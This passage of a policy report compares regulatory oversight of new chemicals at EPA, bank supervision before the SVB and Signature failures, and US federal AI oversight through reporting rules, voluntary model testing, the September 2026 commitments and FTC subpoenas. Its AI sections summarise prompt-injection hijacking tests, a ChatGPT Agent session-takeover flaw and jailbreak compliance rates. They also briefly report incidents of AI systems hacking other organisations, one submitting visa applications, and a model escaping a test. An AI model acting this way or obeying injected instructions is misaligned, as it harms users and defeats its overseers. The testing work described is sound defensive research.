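EPA must now make a formal finding on every new chemical. Production can begin if the agency finds the chemical "not likely to present an unreasonable risk" (Federal Register, *Certain New Chemicals or Significant New Uses*, 2022). If officials find a risk, or have too little information to judge, they must impose restrictions before production begins. A company still has no general duty to run tests before it files, but missing data can now lead to restrictions.

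The reform also gave the agency far more work. According to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), EPA had made formal findings on about 20 percent of submissions before the reform, and its funding for chemical reviews stayed roughly level for six years after it. Of the premanufacture reviews EPA completed from 2017 to 2022, typically fewer than 10 percent were finished within 90 days, and between 53 and 90 percent, depending on the year, took more than six months. In May 2022 the agency was still working on a tenth of the notices it had received in 2018.

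EPA did not consider these deadlines missed, because in almost every case the company had agreed to a "voluntary suspension" of the 90-day review period. A company that needed a favourable finding had little to gain by refusing.

### Were there too few reviewers?

EPA told GAO that a lack of resources, including staff, was the main reason for the delays. The office that reviews chemicals had the equivalent of 305 full-time employees in 2022 and estimated that it needed 374. A shortfall of 18 percent could still make nearly every review late. Suppose an office can handle only 82 of every 100 filings it receives and takes them in order. The unread filings pile up, and after about 13 months a new filing must wait 90 days before anyone opens it. From then on, every review misses a 90-day deadline, however quickly the staff review each filing once they open it.

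The shortage was also worse in some jobs than in others. In June 2022 the new chemicals division had two human health assessors, who are essential to its reviews. It planned to increase that to about 11, but new hires needed long training before they could work alone. A regulator's total headcount can therefore be a misleading measure of its capacity to review filings if every filing has to go through the same few specialists.

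EPA also used some of its capacity badly. A reorganisation in 2020 moved about 15 percent of new-chemical reviewers to work on existing chemicals. Reviewers often had to redo assessments because companies sent information late, and officials admitted that they had not updated the rules on what a notice should contain. The EPA Office of Inspector General (2020) had already warned that poor planning, as well as a lack of staff, put deadlines at risk. In January 2025 GAO found that the new chemicals division did not follow most key programme management practices. *Watchdog pins blame on EPA for chemical review delays* (Borst, 2025) reported that the auditors had sided with chemical manufacturers, who blamed the lack of a standard review process.

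Staffing became the main limit on reviews of new chemicals after 2016, though better management would have eased it. EPA had also been short of staff before the reform, as its 14 challenges a year to secrecy claims suggest, but the effects were harder to see because a chemical could go on sale whether or not anyone had studied it closely. Once companies had to wait for a finding, the shortage produced a queue, and companies bore much of the burden. Industry representatives complained to GAO that the delays held back new chemicals that were typically safer than those they would replace. An environmental group replied that the law was meant to ensure thorough reviews, and that speed was the wrong way to judge them.

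For chemicals already on sale, the public still bears the risk of delay. EPA chose ten of these for its first risk evaluations under the new law and finished nine of those evaluations late. It then had to write rules to control the risks it had found, but by the end of 2022 had proposed only one, for asbestos.

The agency has since tried to speed up its reviews. In May 2025 it announced that more than 500 new chemicals had been under review for longer than the law allows, and that it would assign over 130 more specialists to that backlog and a larger one for pesticides. But after another reorganisation in October 2025, the chemicals office paused its plan for recruiting and keeping staff, and in February 2026 GAO still listed its own 2023 recommendation on workforce planning as partly addressed. *Watchdog warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews* (Borst, June 2026) describes a watchdog's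 criticism that a new approach to completing long-delayed reviews of existing chemicals is a shortcut on safety.

In August 2026 two environmental groups asked a federal appeals court to review EPA's approval of two new chemicals for making semiconductors (Bergeson, 2026, *NGOs Challenge EPA Approval of Two New Chemicals*). Before 2016 the agency could let a new chemical onto the market without making any finding, which left outsiders with little to challenge in court.

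## Bank examination and the failure of Silicon Valley Bank

American bank supervisors see much more of the companies they oversee than drug or chemical regulators do. They can question a bank's managers and read its internal reports at any time of year, and press for changes without going to court. Yet when Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023, its main federal supervisor, the Federal Reserve, had already told it privately about 31 problems that remained unresolved. The Fed's staff had read the confidential information and understood much of it, but acted too slowly.

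### Access, ratings and secrecy

Several agencies share the work of supervising banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own banks and some of the banks themselves. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays insured depositors if a bank fails, supervises many others, and state regulators examine the banks they license. For many years, examiners typically judged a bank once a year by checking its loans and other assets on a given date. A large bank now has a team of examiners assigned to it all year. The team meets managers regularly, reads the reports that managers use, and examines particular subjects in depth. It also takes part in reviews in which supervisors ask several banks the same questions so they can compare the answers.

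Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity (whether it could pay depositors who wanted their money back) and sensitivity to market changes, and they also give it an overall rating. When they find a problem, they send the bank a written demand to fix it, called a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. According to *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016), the bank then draws up a plan with a timetable, and supervisors approve the plan and track its progress. If the bank does too little, supervisors can draw up a private agreement called a memorandum of understanding, or go on to public orders, fines and limits on the bank's growth.

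The ratings, demands and examination reports are confidential supervisory information, which Federal Reserve regulations forbid a bank to publish without permission. This secrecy has a good reason, since depositors who learned of a bad rating might withdraw their money and cause the failure that examiners were trying to prevent. But it can also restrict supervisors. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the regional bank that supervised his company. Officials considered removing him after they discussed downgrading SVB. They decided against it to avoid revealing confidential information and perhaps alarming the market, according to ABA Banking Journal (2023). The public saw SVB's file only after the bank failed, when the Federal Reserve decided that the public interest outweighed confidentiality.

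Supervisors learned much more by examining SVB than they would have from written filings alone. From 2017, the bank repeatedly exceeded its own limit on long-term interest rate risk. In April 2022 its managers responded by changing their model's assumptions about how long customers would leave money in their accounts, which did not reduce the actual risk. A regulator that received only a quarterly statement of whether the bank was within its limits would have seen an apparent improvement. The Fed's examiners could study the model itself, and in November 2022 they told the bank that its interest rate simulations were unreliable.

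### What examiners knew about SVB

SVB held deposits for technology companies and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds. The bonds lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. For example, a ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year is worth about 20 percent less once investors can earn 4 percent on a new one. A bank can wait for its bonds to be repaid in full if depositors keep their money there. But most of SVB's deposits were too large for federal insurance to cover, so its customers had reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

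On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on March 10. California's regulator closed the bank that day.

The Federal Reserve then reviewed its own conduct. According to its *Preface* (2023), staff who had not directly supervised SVB wrote the review in less than seven weeks, with full access to the files. They acknowledged that they were writing with hindsight and that a longer investigation might reach different conclusions. The dates in the table come from the review.

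| Date | What supervisors found or did | Bank's overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Rated the bank's liquidity 1, or "strong" | 2 |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings about how it managed liquidity | 2 |
| May 2022 | Issued three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit | 2 |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank for the first time since at least 2017 | 3 |
| November 2022 | Issued a finding on interest rate modelling and planned a further downgrade | 3 |
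| December 2022 | Told senior officials that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year | 3 |
| February 2023 | Named the bank to the Fed's board as having "significant safety and soundness risks" | 3 |
| March 2023 | Were still drafting a memorandum of understanding when the bank failed | 3 |

Examiners had also misjudged some of the dangers. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* explains that a standard measure treated deposits as stable unless they were of certain types that banks tend to lose quickly. SVB had few of those, so its deposits looked stable, but its ordinary accounts were large, uninsured and concentrated in one industry. In three successive annual examinations, examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, but for most of that time they offered only advice. From July 2022 SVB repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive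 heavy withdrawals. Supervisors accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational", although the shortfall broke a regulation and should have led to an urgent demand to fix it.

A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors already had considerable powers but had behaved like management consultants and paid too little attention to the financial risks that can destroy a bank. The 31 open findings give this argument some support. About half concerned computer systems, data and outside suppliers, while six concerned liquidity and only one concerned interest rate risk. Weak passwords and poor supplier contracts can do real damage, but a long list of findings may have made it harder for managers and supervisors to see which ones mattered most. An AI regulator could have the same problem if it sent a developer dozens of comments on its paperwork and one on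 a safeguard that did not work.

### Why supervisors did not act sooner

Part of the explanation is that too few people were watching SVB while it grew. In 2018, after Congress loosened the rules for mid-sized banks, the Fed raised the asset threshold for a larger team and tougher supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. This delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years. Examiners' scheduled hours on the bank fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic. Its supervisory team of about eight came from groups that mostly examined smaller and simpler banks. The Fed's inspector general also found that supervision had failed to keep up with the bank's growth and complexity (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

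SVB crossed the $100 billion threshold in 2021, and the San Francisco Fed got approval for a team of 20. The new examiners had to learn about the bank from the beginning. Supervisors had been reluctant to prepare earlier because senior officials did not want them to apply large-bank standards to a smaller bank. California's revenue threshold for AI risk summaries can create the same problem, since officials may know little about a fast-growing developer when it crosses it.

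The new team found serious problems within months, and in autumn 2021 it considered rating the bank's governance as deficient. But the previous team, which had little time, had given the bank a generous rating of satisfactory only that July, and supervisors decided that they lacked enough evidence to overturn it. They postponed the downgrade until they had finished another examination, and delivered it in August 2022.

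Staff told the Federal Reserve reviewers that after 2018 the burden of proof had shifted from banks to supervisors. They described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. In 2021 staff told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding about its computer systems, then dropped it because they thought policymakers would not support it. No written policy required this. The reviewers admitted that the effect of the change was hard to judge, and staff who had failed to act had an obvious reason to blame their superiors. Still, a legal power does little good if examiners expect their superiors to object to its use.

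Supervisors also needed one another's agreement. The San Francisco Fed officially set the ratings, but in practice it sought consensus with the staff of the Fed's board in Washington, who also had to approve enforcement action against a bank of this size. The memorandum that followed the August downgrade had to pass through the San Francisco Fed, two offices in Washington and California's regulator. Officials also paused to consider whether it should include the results of upcoming examinations, and it was still a draft more than seven months after they began work on it.

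The Washington staff who took part in these decisions also graded San Francisco's supervision. They rated its programmes for regional and large banks "strong" or "effective" every year from 2019 to 2022, and in 2022 they praised the SVB team's ability.

It is uncertain whether faster action would have saved the bank. By late 2022 SVB already had large losses on its bonds, which a memorandum could not have reversed. If supervisors had made firm demands in 2021, before interest rates rose, managers would have had time to buy fewer long-term bonds or protect the bank against higher rates.

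### Vacancies at Signature Bank's supervisor

Signature Bank of New York, which had $110 billion in assets, failed two days after SVB. Its main federal supervisor, the FDIC, had trouble finding examiners. FDIC (2023) found that since 2020 an average of 40 percent of the 61 large-bank examiner positions in the agency's New York region had been vacant or filled by temporary staff. From 2017 onwards, the team assigned to Signature was short of at least one person 60 percent of the time, and 17 people served on it. The FDIC twice advertised the job of leading the team, found no qualified applicants, and gave the work to a supervisor who had to keep doing his existing job.

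The vacancies affected how quickly and how well the team worked. Half of its letters on in-depth examinations missed the agency's 45-day target. In March 2022 the regional office sent more experienced examiners to study how Signature's board and senior managers ran the bank. These examiners found fundamental weaknesses, which officials thought had probably existed for years without the regular team noticing.

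The examiners discussed their findings with Signature in May 2022 but did not send the letter until January 2023, because the regional office first wanted to finish its overdue report on 2021. That report, sent in December, described the bank's management as satisfactory. The letter, sent about 40 days later, was much more critical. Signature's response to the most serious findings was due on March 9. The bank asked for more time and failed on March 12. The FDIC had kept its overall rating at 2 until March 11, when it lowered the rating to 5.

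FDIC officials blamed the shortage of examiners on New York's cost of living, better pay at other regulators and private companies, and less demanding jobs at the same grade elsewhere in the agency. The New York Department of Financial Services, which also supervised Signature and has since been given the state's AI oversight office, was chronically short of examiners too, according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Faces Pay Gap Challenges in Bolstering Bank Examination Staff* (2023). But the FDIC's reviewers also held regional managers responsible for how they used the staff they had. Even without more examiners, the FDIC office could have sent Signature the findings before finishing the previous year's report.

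### Two supervisors for almost 500 lenders

Nobody knows what would have happened at SVB and Signature with larger examination teams, so the two cases cannot show how much difference staffing makes in general. Comparing many banks is also misleading, because regulators send more examiners to banks that are already in trouble, which might make it look as if examiners cause bank failures.

*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studies a case in which a regulator lost most of its supervision staff for reasons unrelated to the banks it supervised. In the early 1980s, twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which mainly lent money to home buyers. One of the twelve moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas in September 1983. Texas politicians had wanted the move for decades, and the official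 justification was that Dallas had a better airport. Of the 48 employees in the supervision division, 37 quit rather than relocate. Most of the 11 who stayed were clerical staff or junior assistants, which left two field supervisors to oversee almost 500 thrifts across five states.

The rules for federally licensed thrifts stayed the same and applied equally in other regions, so the main change in the affected region was how closely thrifts were supervised. This is close to an experiment in which a researcher removes the supervisors from one group of lenders but not another. Kandrac and Schlusche measured the share of each thrift's assets in risky property investments, such as loans to developers. They calculated how much this share changed in the affected region after the move and subtracted the change elsewhere. For example, if the share had risen from 10 to 16 percent in the region and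 from 8 to 9 percent elsewhere, the estimated effect would be 6 − 1 = 5 percentage points.

In an earlier draft, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) estimated the average effect at between 3.5 and 5 percentage points, rising to more than 7 by the end of 1985. The average thrift then had capital equal to about 3.5 percent of its assets, so losing half of an extra 7 percent would have wiped out that capital. Thrifts in the region also grew 15 to 21 percent more than others. The extra risk-taking stopped increasing in 1986, when other regions lent 250 supervisors and examiners for an intensive six-week inspection that sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department.

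The thrifts kept filing financial reports throughout this period, so filing alone evidently did not restrain them. The reports also made them look safer to anyone who checked only the headline ratio of capital to assets. That ratio rose slightly compared with that of thrifts elsewhere, because they made greater use of items such as goodwill and deferred losses, which accounting rules let them count as capital. Without those items, the ratio fell by about one percentage point.

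The researchers estimated that the loss of supervisors led to about 24 additional failures, which cost the government's insurance fund $5.4 billion. This estimate is rougher than the others because they measured how risky investments affected the chance of failure in other regions, then applied the result to the extra risk in this one. Failed thrifts in the region were also about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have had too little capital a year before they closed, which suggests that regulators were slower to shut them down.

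The main competing explanation is that something else changed in the region at the same time, such as the oil industry. Kandrac and Schlusche found the same pattern when they compared thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, with those in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another supervisory region. Commercial banks in the affected region, which had different supervisors, showed no similar increase in risky lending. These checks make the result fairly convincing, but it comes from a single event in which supervision almost disappeared just after Congress had allowed thrifts to make new kinds of risky investments. An AI office short of a fifth of its staff would probably see a much smaller effect. The study also cannot separate the effect of losing people from the effect of losing their experience.

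### Banks that get more attention

Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser studied smaller differences in supervision, using records of how Federal Reserve examiners spent their time between 2006 and 2014. The Fed divides the country into twelve districts, whose boundaries date from its founding and no longer reflect where the big banks are. In 2014 the largest bank holding company in the St. Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A company with $26 billion would therefore be a much higher priority for supervisors in St. Louis than in New York. The researchers found that the top companies in each district, roughly the five largest, received more than twice as many examiner hours as their size, complexity and condition would predict.

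Hirtle and colleagues then matched these companies with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. They reported in the *Journal of Finance* in 2020 that companies that received more supervisory attention had less risky loans and less volatile results, especially in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. In a 2019 version of the paper, they estimated that the share of loans in trouble was about 15 to 25 percent lower at these companies. A 20 percent increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9 to 10 percent fall in the volatility of earnings.

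This study is better evidence than the thrift study on whether an office that already has some staff would benefit from more, but weaker evidence about cause. The largest bank in a district may differ from its match in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how much local competition it faces. They could count examiners' hours but could not judge the quality of the work or tell which activities reduced risk. The method also leaves out the very largest banks, which have no close match and may resemble frontier AI developers more than a regional lender does. Federal Reserve employees wrote both studies, and the Federal Reserve has an interest in showing that supervision works, although the studies' methods do not depend on examiners' opinions of their own success.

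### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Fed's current leaders think supervisors have been looking at the wrong things. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, completed a reorganisation of the oversight unit in June 2026, according to *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (PYMNTS, 2026). She also commissioned a new report on SVB. That September, she said its early results supported her call for supervisors to adopt new reporting practices, according to *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report* (Campbell, 2026).

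In October the Fed announced that it would organise bank supervision into five regions, each with a single leader, according to *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision* (Berry, 2026). The Fed also plans to raise the bank size at which tougher standards apply.

Supporters of a narrower focus can point out that interest rate risk appeared only once in SVB's list of supervisory findings. Clearer responsibility might also help supervisors avoid the months of consultation that delayed action against the bank. The case for caution rests on the Fed's 2023 review, which attributed some of the delay to the earlier increase in the size threshold and to pressure on examiners to prove more before acting. These arguments are partly compatible, since supervisors could spend less time on minor procedures and still intervene earlier when a bank's finances look weak. Raising the threshold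 is harder to defend on the evidence from SVB, because it could again leave a fast-growing bank with a small supervisory team for longer.

The FDIC's staffing problem has also continued. In February 2025, four Democratic senators asked the agency's inspector general to examine the acting chairman's decision to withdraw more than 200 job offers to bank examiners, according to Orrick's *Democratic senators pen letter to FDIC OIG on New York office staffing* (2025). After Signature Bank failed, the inspector general recommended that the agency rethink how it attracts, keeps and assigns staff, and still lists that recommendation as open.

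## US federal reports on training runs and voluntary model testing

No federal law lets officials demand records from frontier AI developers at any time, as bank supervisors can from the companies they oversee. In October 2023, President Biden used an old defence law to demand reports from developers, but President Trump ended the effort on his first day in office. Federal officials have since relied mainly on voluntary agreements, although in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began to compel documents from two developers.

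### Reports under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, including one that lets officials require companies to answer questions about what they can produce. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses this power to survey industries that matter to the military. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, directed the department to use the act to collect information from AI developers.

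The order applied to companies developing, or intending to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. A company had to describe its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from intruders. It also had to report who held the model's weights, how it guarded them against theft, how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to make it safer.

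Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the training threshold in 10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. At a more realistic 40 percent of that speed, it would take about a month. Officials could therefore use the reports to work out which companies might soon train a model that the order covered.

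When Biden signed the order, no publicly known model had crossed the main threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. The duty to report plans was therefore more useful at first than the duty to report results, because officials could learn about a training run before it began.

In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had used the act to compel developers to report. The Bureau later called this a pilot survey, and in September 2024 it proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. A company would tell the Bureau about any training run or cluster above the thresholds that it had under way or planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

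The Bureau estimated that the rule would cover no more than 15 companies and take them a total of 5,000 hours a year. Even if all 15 had filed every quarter, the Bureau would have received only 60 sets of answers a year. A small expert team could have read them carefully, so a backlog like EPA's was unlikely. Storage was a harder problem, and the Bureau asked the public how it should collect and keep such sensitive material.

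Under the Defense Production Act, the government could have prosecuted a company for wilfully refusing to answer, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. But the order gave officials no power to delay or block a model if its red-team results alarmed them. They could have warned other agencies or tried to persuade the company.

Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, and critics argued that Congress had passed the act to secure military supplies, not to regulate software. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Bureau had issued a final rule.

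No public record appears to show which companies answered the pilot survey, what they sent, or whether any official acted on it. The act's confidentiality rules partly explain this, since officials normally cannot publish a company's answers. But they could have published the number of reports, or said whether any had led to a test or a change of policy, without revealing anything sensitive. The survey shows that a government can start demanding reports within three months, but it provides no evidence that the government can use them.

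### Testing by agreement

The Biden administration also set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate companies. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and told it to focus on national security and American competitiveness.

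Its early work showed how much a skilled tester can add to a company's own results. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), by the institute's technical staff, examined attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email. The staff tested an agent that ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack in an existing set succeeded 11 percent of the time. The staff then worked with British colleagues to devise new attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 81 percent of the time. A developer could have truthfully filed the 11 percent figure and still badly misled officials about the risk.

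The tests also led to repairs. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that the centre's testers had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites on a customer's behalf. An attacker could combine them with a hijacking technique to take control of the agent's computer session and impersonate the customer on other sites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. This is a clear case of government testers finding a danger that the developer had missed, but OpenAI chose to publish it, and outsiders cannot know whether a company has ever ignored a finding.

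The centre can test some models without an agreement with the developer. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which lets anyone download their weights. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the test. Outside researchers could repeat this work and dispute it, which they cannot do with a confidential test of an unreleased American model.

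The centre has since gained access to more of those models. MeriTalk reports that it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, having already renegotiated those with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's priorities. Under the new agreements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the centre can test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. These versions let testers check whether a model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon could do so if a thief stole its weights and removed the safeguards. Since the agreements only permit developers to supply these versions, developers can also decline.

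### A small centre that stopped publishing

The centre has had little money for this work. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overheads, that would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computers. EPA's chemicals office had several times as many people and still finished few reviews of new chemicals on time. The centre tests far fewer products, but it has no settled methods for testing them, and the companies it tests pay the specialists it needs much more than the government can.

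A House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, said this was too little. He proposed authorising $100 million a year and removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Roll Call reported that the committee's chairman also wanted more than $20 million. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

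The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. In November the centre still had no permanent head.

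By then the centre had also stopped publishing its research. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an order to stop releasing reports on what leading models can do. In August, members of Congress began asking about the missing reports. Security could justify removing some details, but the centre had previously published useful figures without helping attackers.

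The White House has also kept secret the voluntary framework for testing frontier models that it finalised in August 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Democrats in Congress asked for an explanation in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over the most important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore don't know what the government tests for or how any recent American model performed.

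Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Some critics fear that political appointees could soften its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring more attention and money. Both could happen, but now that the centre has stopped publishing, outsiders would find it very hard to notice an altered finding.

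### The September 2026 commitments

On September 29, 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers, Trump met the heads of several AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists four promises each company made. Each would adopt internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model does what its developer intends), and give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems. Each would also submit to outside assessment and have an independent committee of its board review internal reports on the controls.

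The agreement originally contained no dates, but in early December the companies accepted a timetable, described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a schedule for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it must put minimum internal standards for those controls in place and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

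A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor and giving the auditor little to examine. Under the terms Duball describes, the reports on internal controls go to a committee of the company's own board. An independent committee may well take the reports seriously, because directors can replace executives and a regulator usually cannot. But the directors also answer to shareholders, who may lose money if a release is delayed.

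Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and announced no penalties for breaking it. He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). He also argued that models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them. That is a fair point, but it also applies to the new auditors. Rivals have some reason to expose one another's failures, but they rarely have access to one another's unreleased models.

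If a company breaks its promises, the government can criticise it publicly, exclude it from future meetings, or look for a violation of existing law, most obviously the ban on deceptive business practices, which the FTC enforces. A company that advertised an independent audit and never held one might have violated that ban. The FTC would probably have to show that the claim was likely to mislead customers and affect their choices. It generally cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind. Instead, it usually obtains an order and can seek fines if the company later violates it. A company that makes vague promises or sets weak standards for its controls may also keep its word without becoming much safer.

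The White House has assigned the follow-up to a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models.

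The task force has also told companies to report incidents immediately. Its first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications to the government. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the task force's leaders warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated", and Emil Michael, a senior defence official, will build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Yet the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, so compliance seems to depend on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the administration. That can be a strong motive for a company that sells to the government, but officials still have no definition of a reportable incident and no fixed penalty for hiding one.

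### Subpoenas from the Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can compel a company to produce documents. It opened an investigation of AI developers in the summer of 2026, and an official confirmed in September that the investigation covered OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models (Capelouto and Gold, 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*). On October 14 the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena it can use before filing a lawsuit. An agency spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

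The FTC's demands to large AI companies each run to more than 50 pages. They cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency also plans to compel top executives to answer questions and to send demands to outside AI organisations later. A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand. If the company refuses to comply, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce the demand.

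This gives federal officials the power to demand information, which the testing centre lacks. The FTC could demand the transcripts behind a safety claim, or emails showing what managers knew before an incident, even if the company would not have volunteered them. If the two agencies compare what they have, they could also find out whether OpenAI and Anthropic described their models accurately to the centre. Documents obtained this way are normally exempt from freedom of information requests, so the public may see them only if the FTC sues or settles.

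The investigation is a poor substitute for regular filings, however. It is based on consumer protection law, and Curi reports that the FTC is concentrating on possible violations of that law. Consumer protection laws fit some AI disputes well, such as the lawsuit that a group of state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands, for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. These laws fit less well when an unreleased model escapes from a test, because the company may not have sold the model or told consumers anything about it.

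An investigation is also temporary and looks mainly at past events. The FTC cannot delay a new model's release while its lawyers review documents. A company that expects a lawsuit will probably have lawyers check each sentence it sends. Including METR in the investigation may similarly affect outside testing, because developers share unreleased models and internal records with evaluators voluntarily, and some may share less if they think the FTC will later ask for the evaluator's notes. This has not been shown to happen, but it is a foreseeable risk of investigating a nonprofit alongside the companies it tests.

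### Cooperation without a statute

People who favour voluntary access argue that companies are more candid with testers who cannot punish them, and that agreements can adapt to new models faster than regulations can. The ChatGPT Agent case supports them. OpenAI had good reason to help testers who wanted to find flaws and leave the repairs to the company, and it fixed the flaws in a day. The Bureau of Industry and Security, by contrast, took more than ten months to propose its reporting rule and never finished it. Companies may even want a stronger tester. ABC News reported that, by August 2026, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

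The opposing view is that an arrangement without a statute can end whenever a company or a president loses interest. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR after the September meeting that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. According to Duball, Trump still opposes federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress's earlier proposals had become obsolete and consensus was hard to reach.

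Events since 2023 complicate both positions. The compulsory reports ended in a day because they depended on an executive order that the next president could revoke. The voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived the same change of government, although officials renegotiated them. So legal compulsion did not make an arrangement last when Congress had not specifically provided for it. But the centre's independence and published reports, which would let outsiders judge whether the tests are any good, survived less well than the agreements.

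The argument about candour is also weaker for some kinds of information than for others. A developer benefits from learning about software flaws that criminals could exploit, so it will often share what testers need to find them. It gains much less from showing officials that its managers overruled a safety team, or that a profitable model is too dangerous to release. Congress could keep voluntary research agreements for information about software flaws and require reports on these less welcome findings, much as bank examiners combine informal meetings with a legal right to inspect records. The House bill to establish the centre in law would protect it from abolition by a future president, but would not by itself require developers to give it their models.

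## Model testing by the UK AI Security Institute

The British government also needs developers' consent to test unreleased models, but it has put far more money and expertise into the work than Washington has. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, it was founded to give officials the understanding they would need to make policy and regulation. AISI has no regulatory powers, so it cannot demand a document, fine a developer or delay a release. Its record therefore shows how much a government can learn with only its own expertise and developers' voluntary cooperation.

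### Recruiting researchers into government

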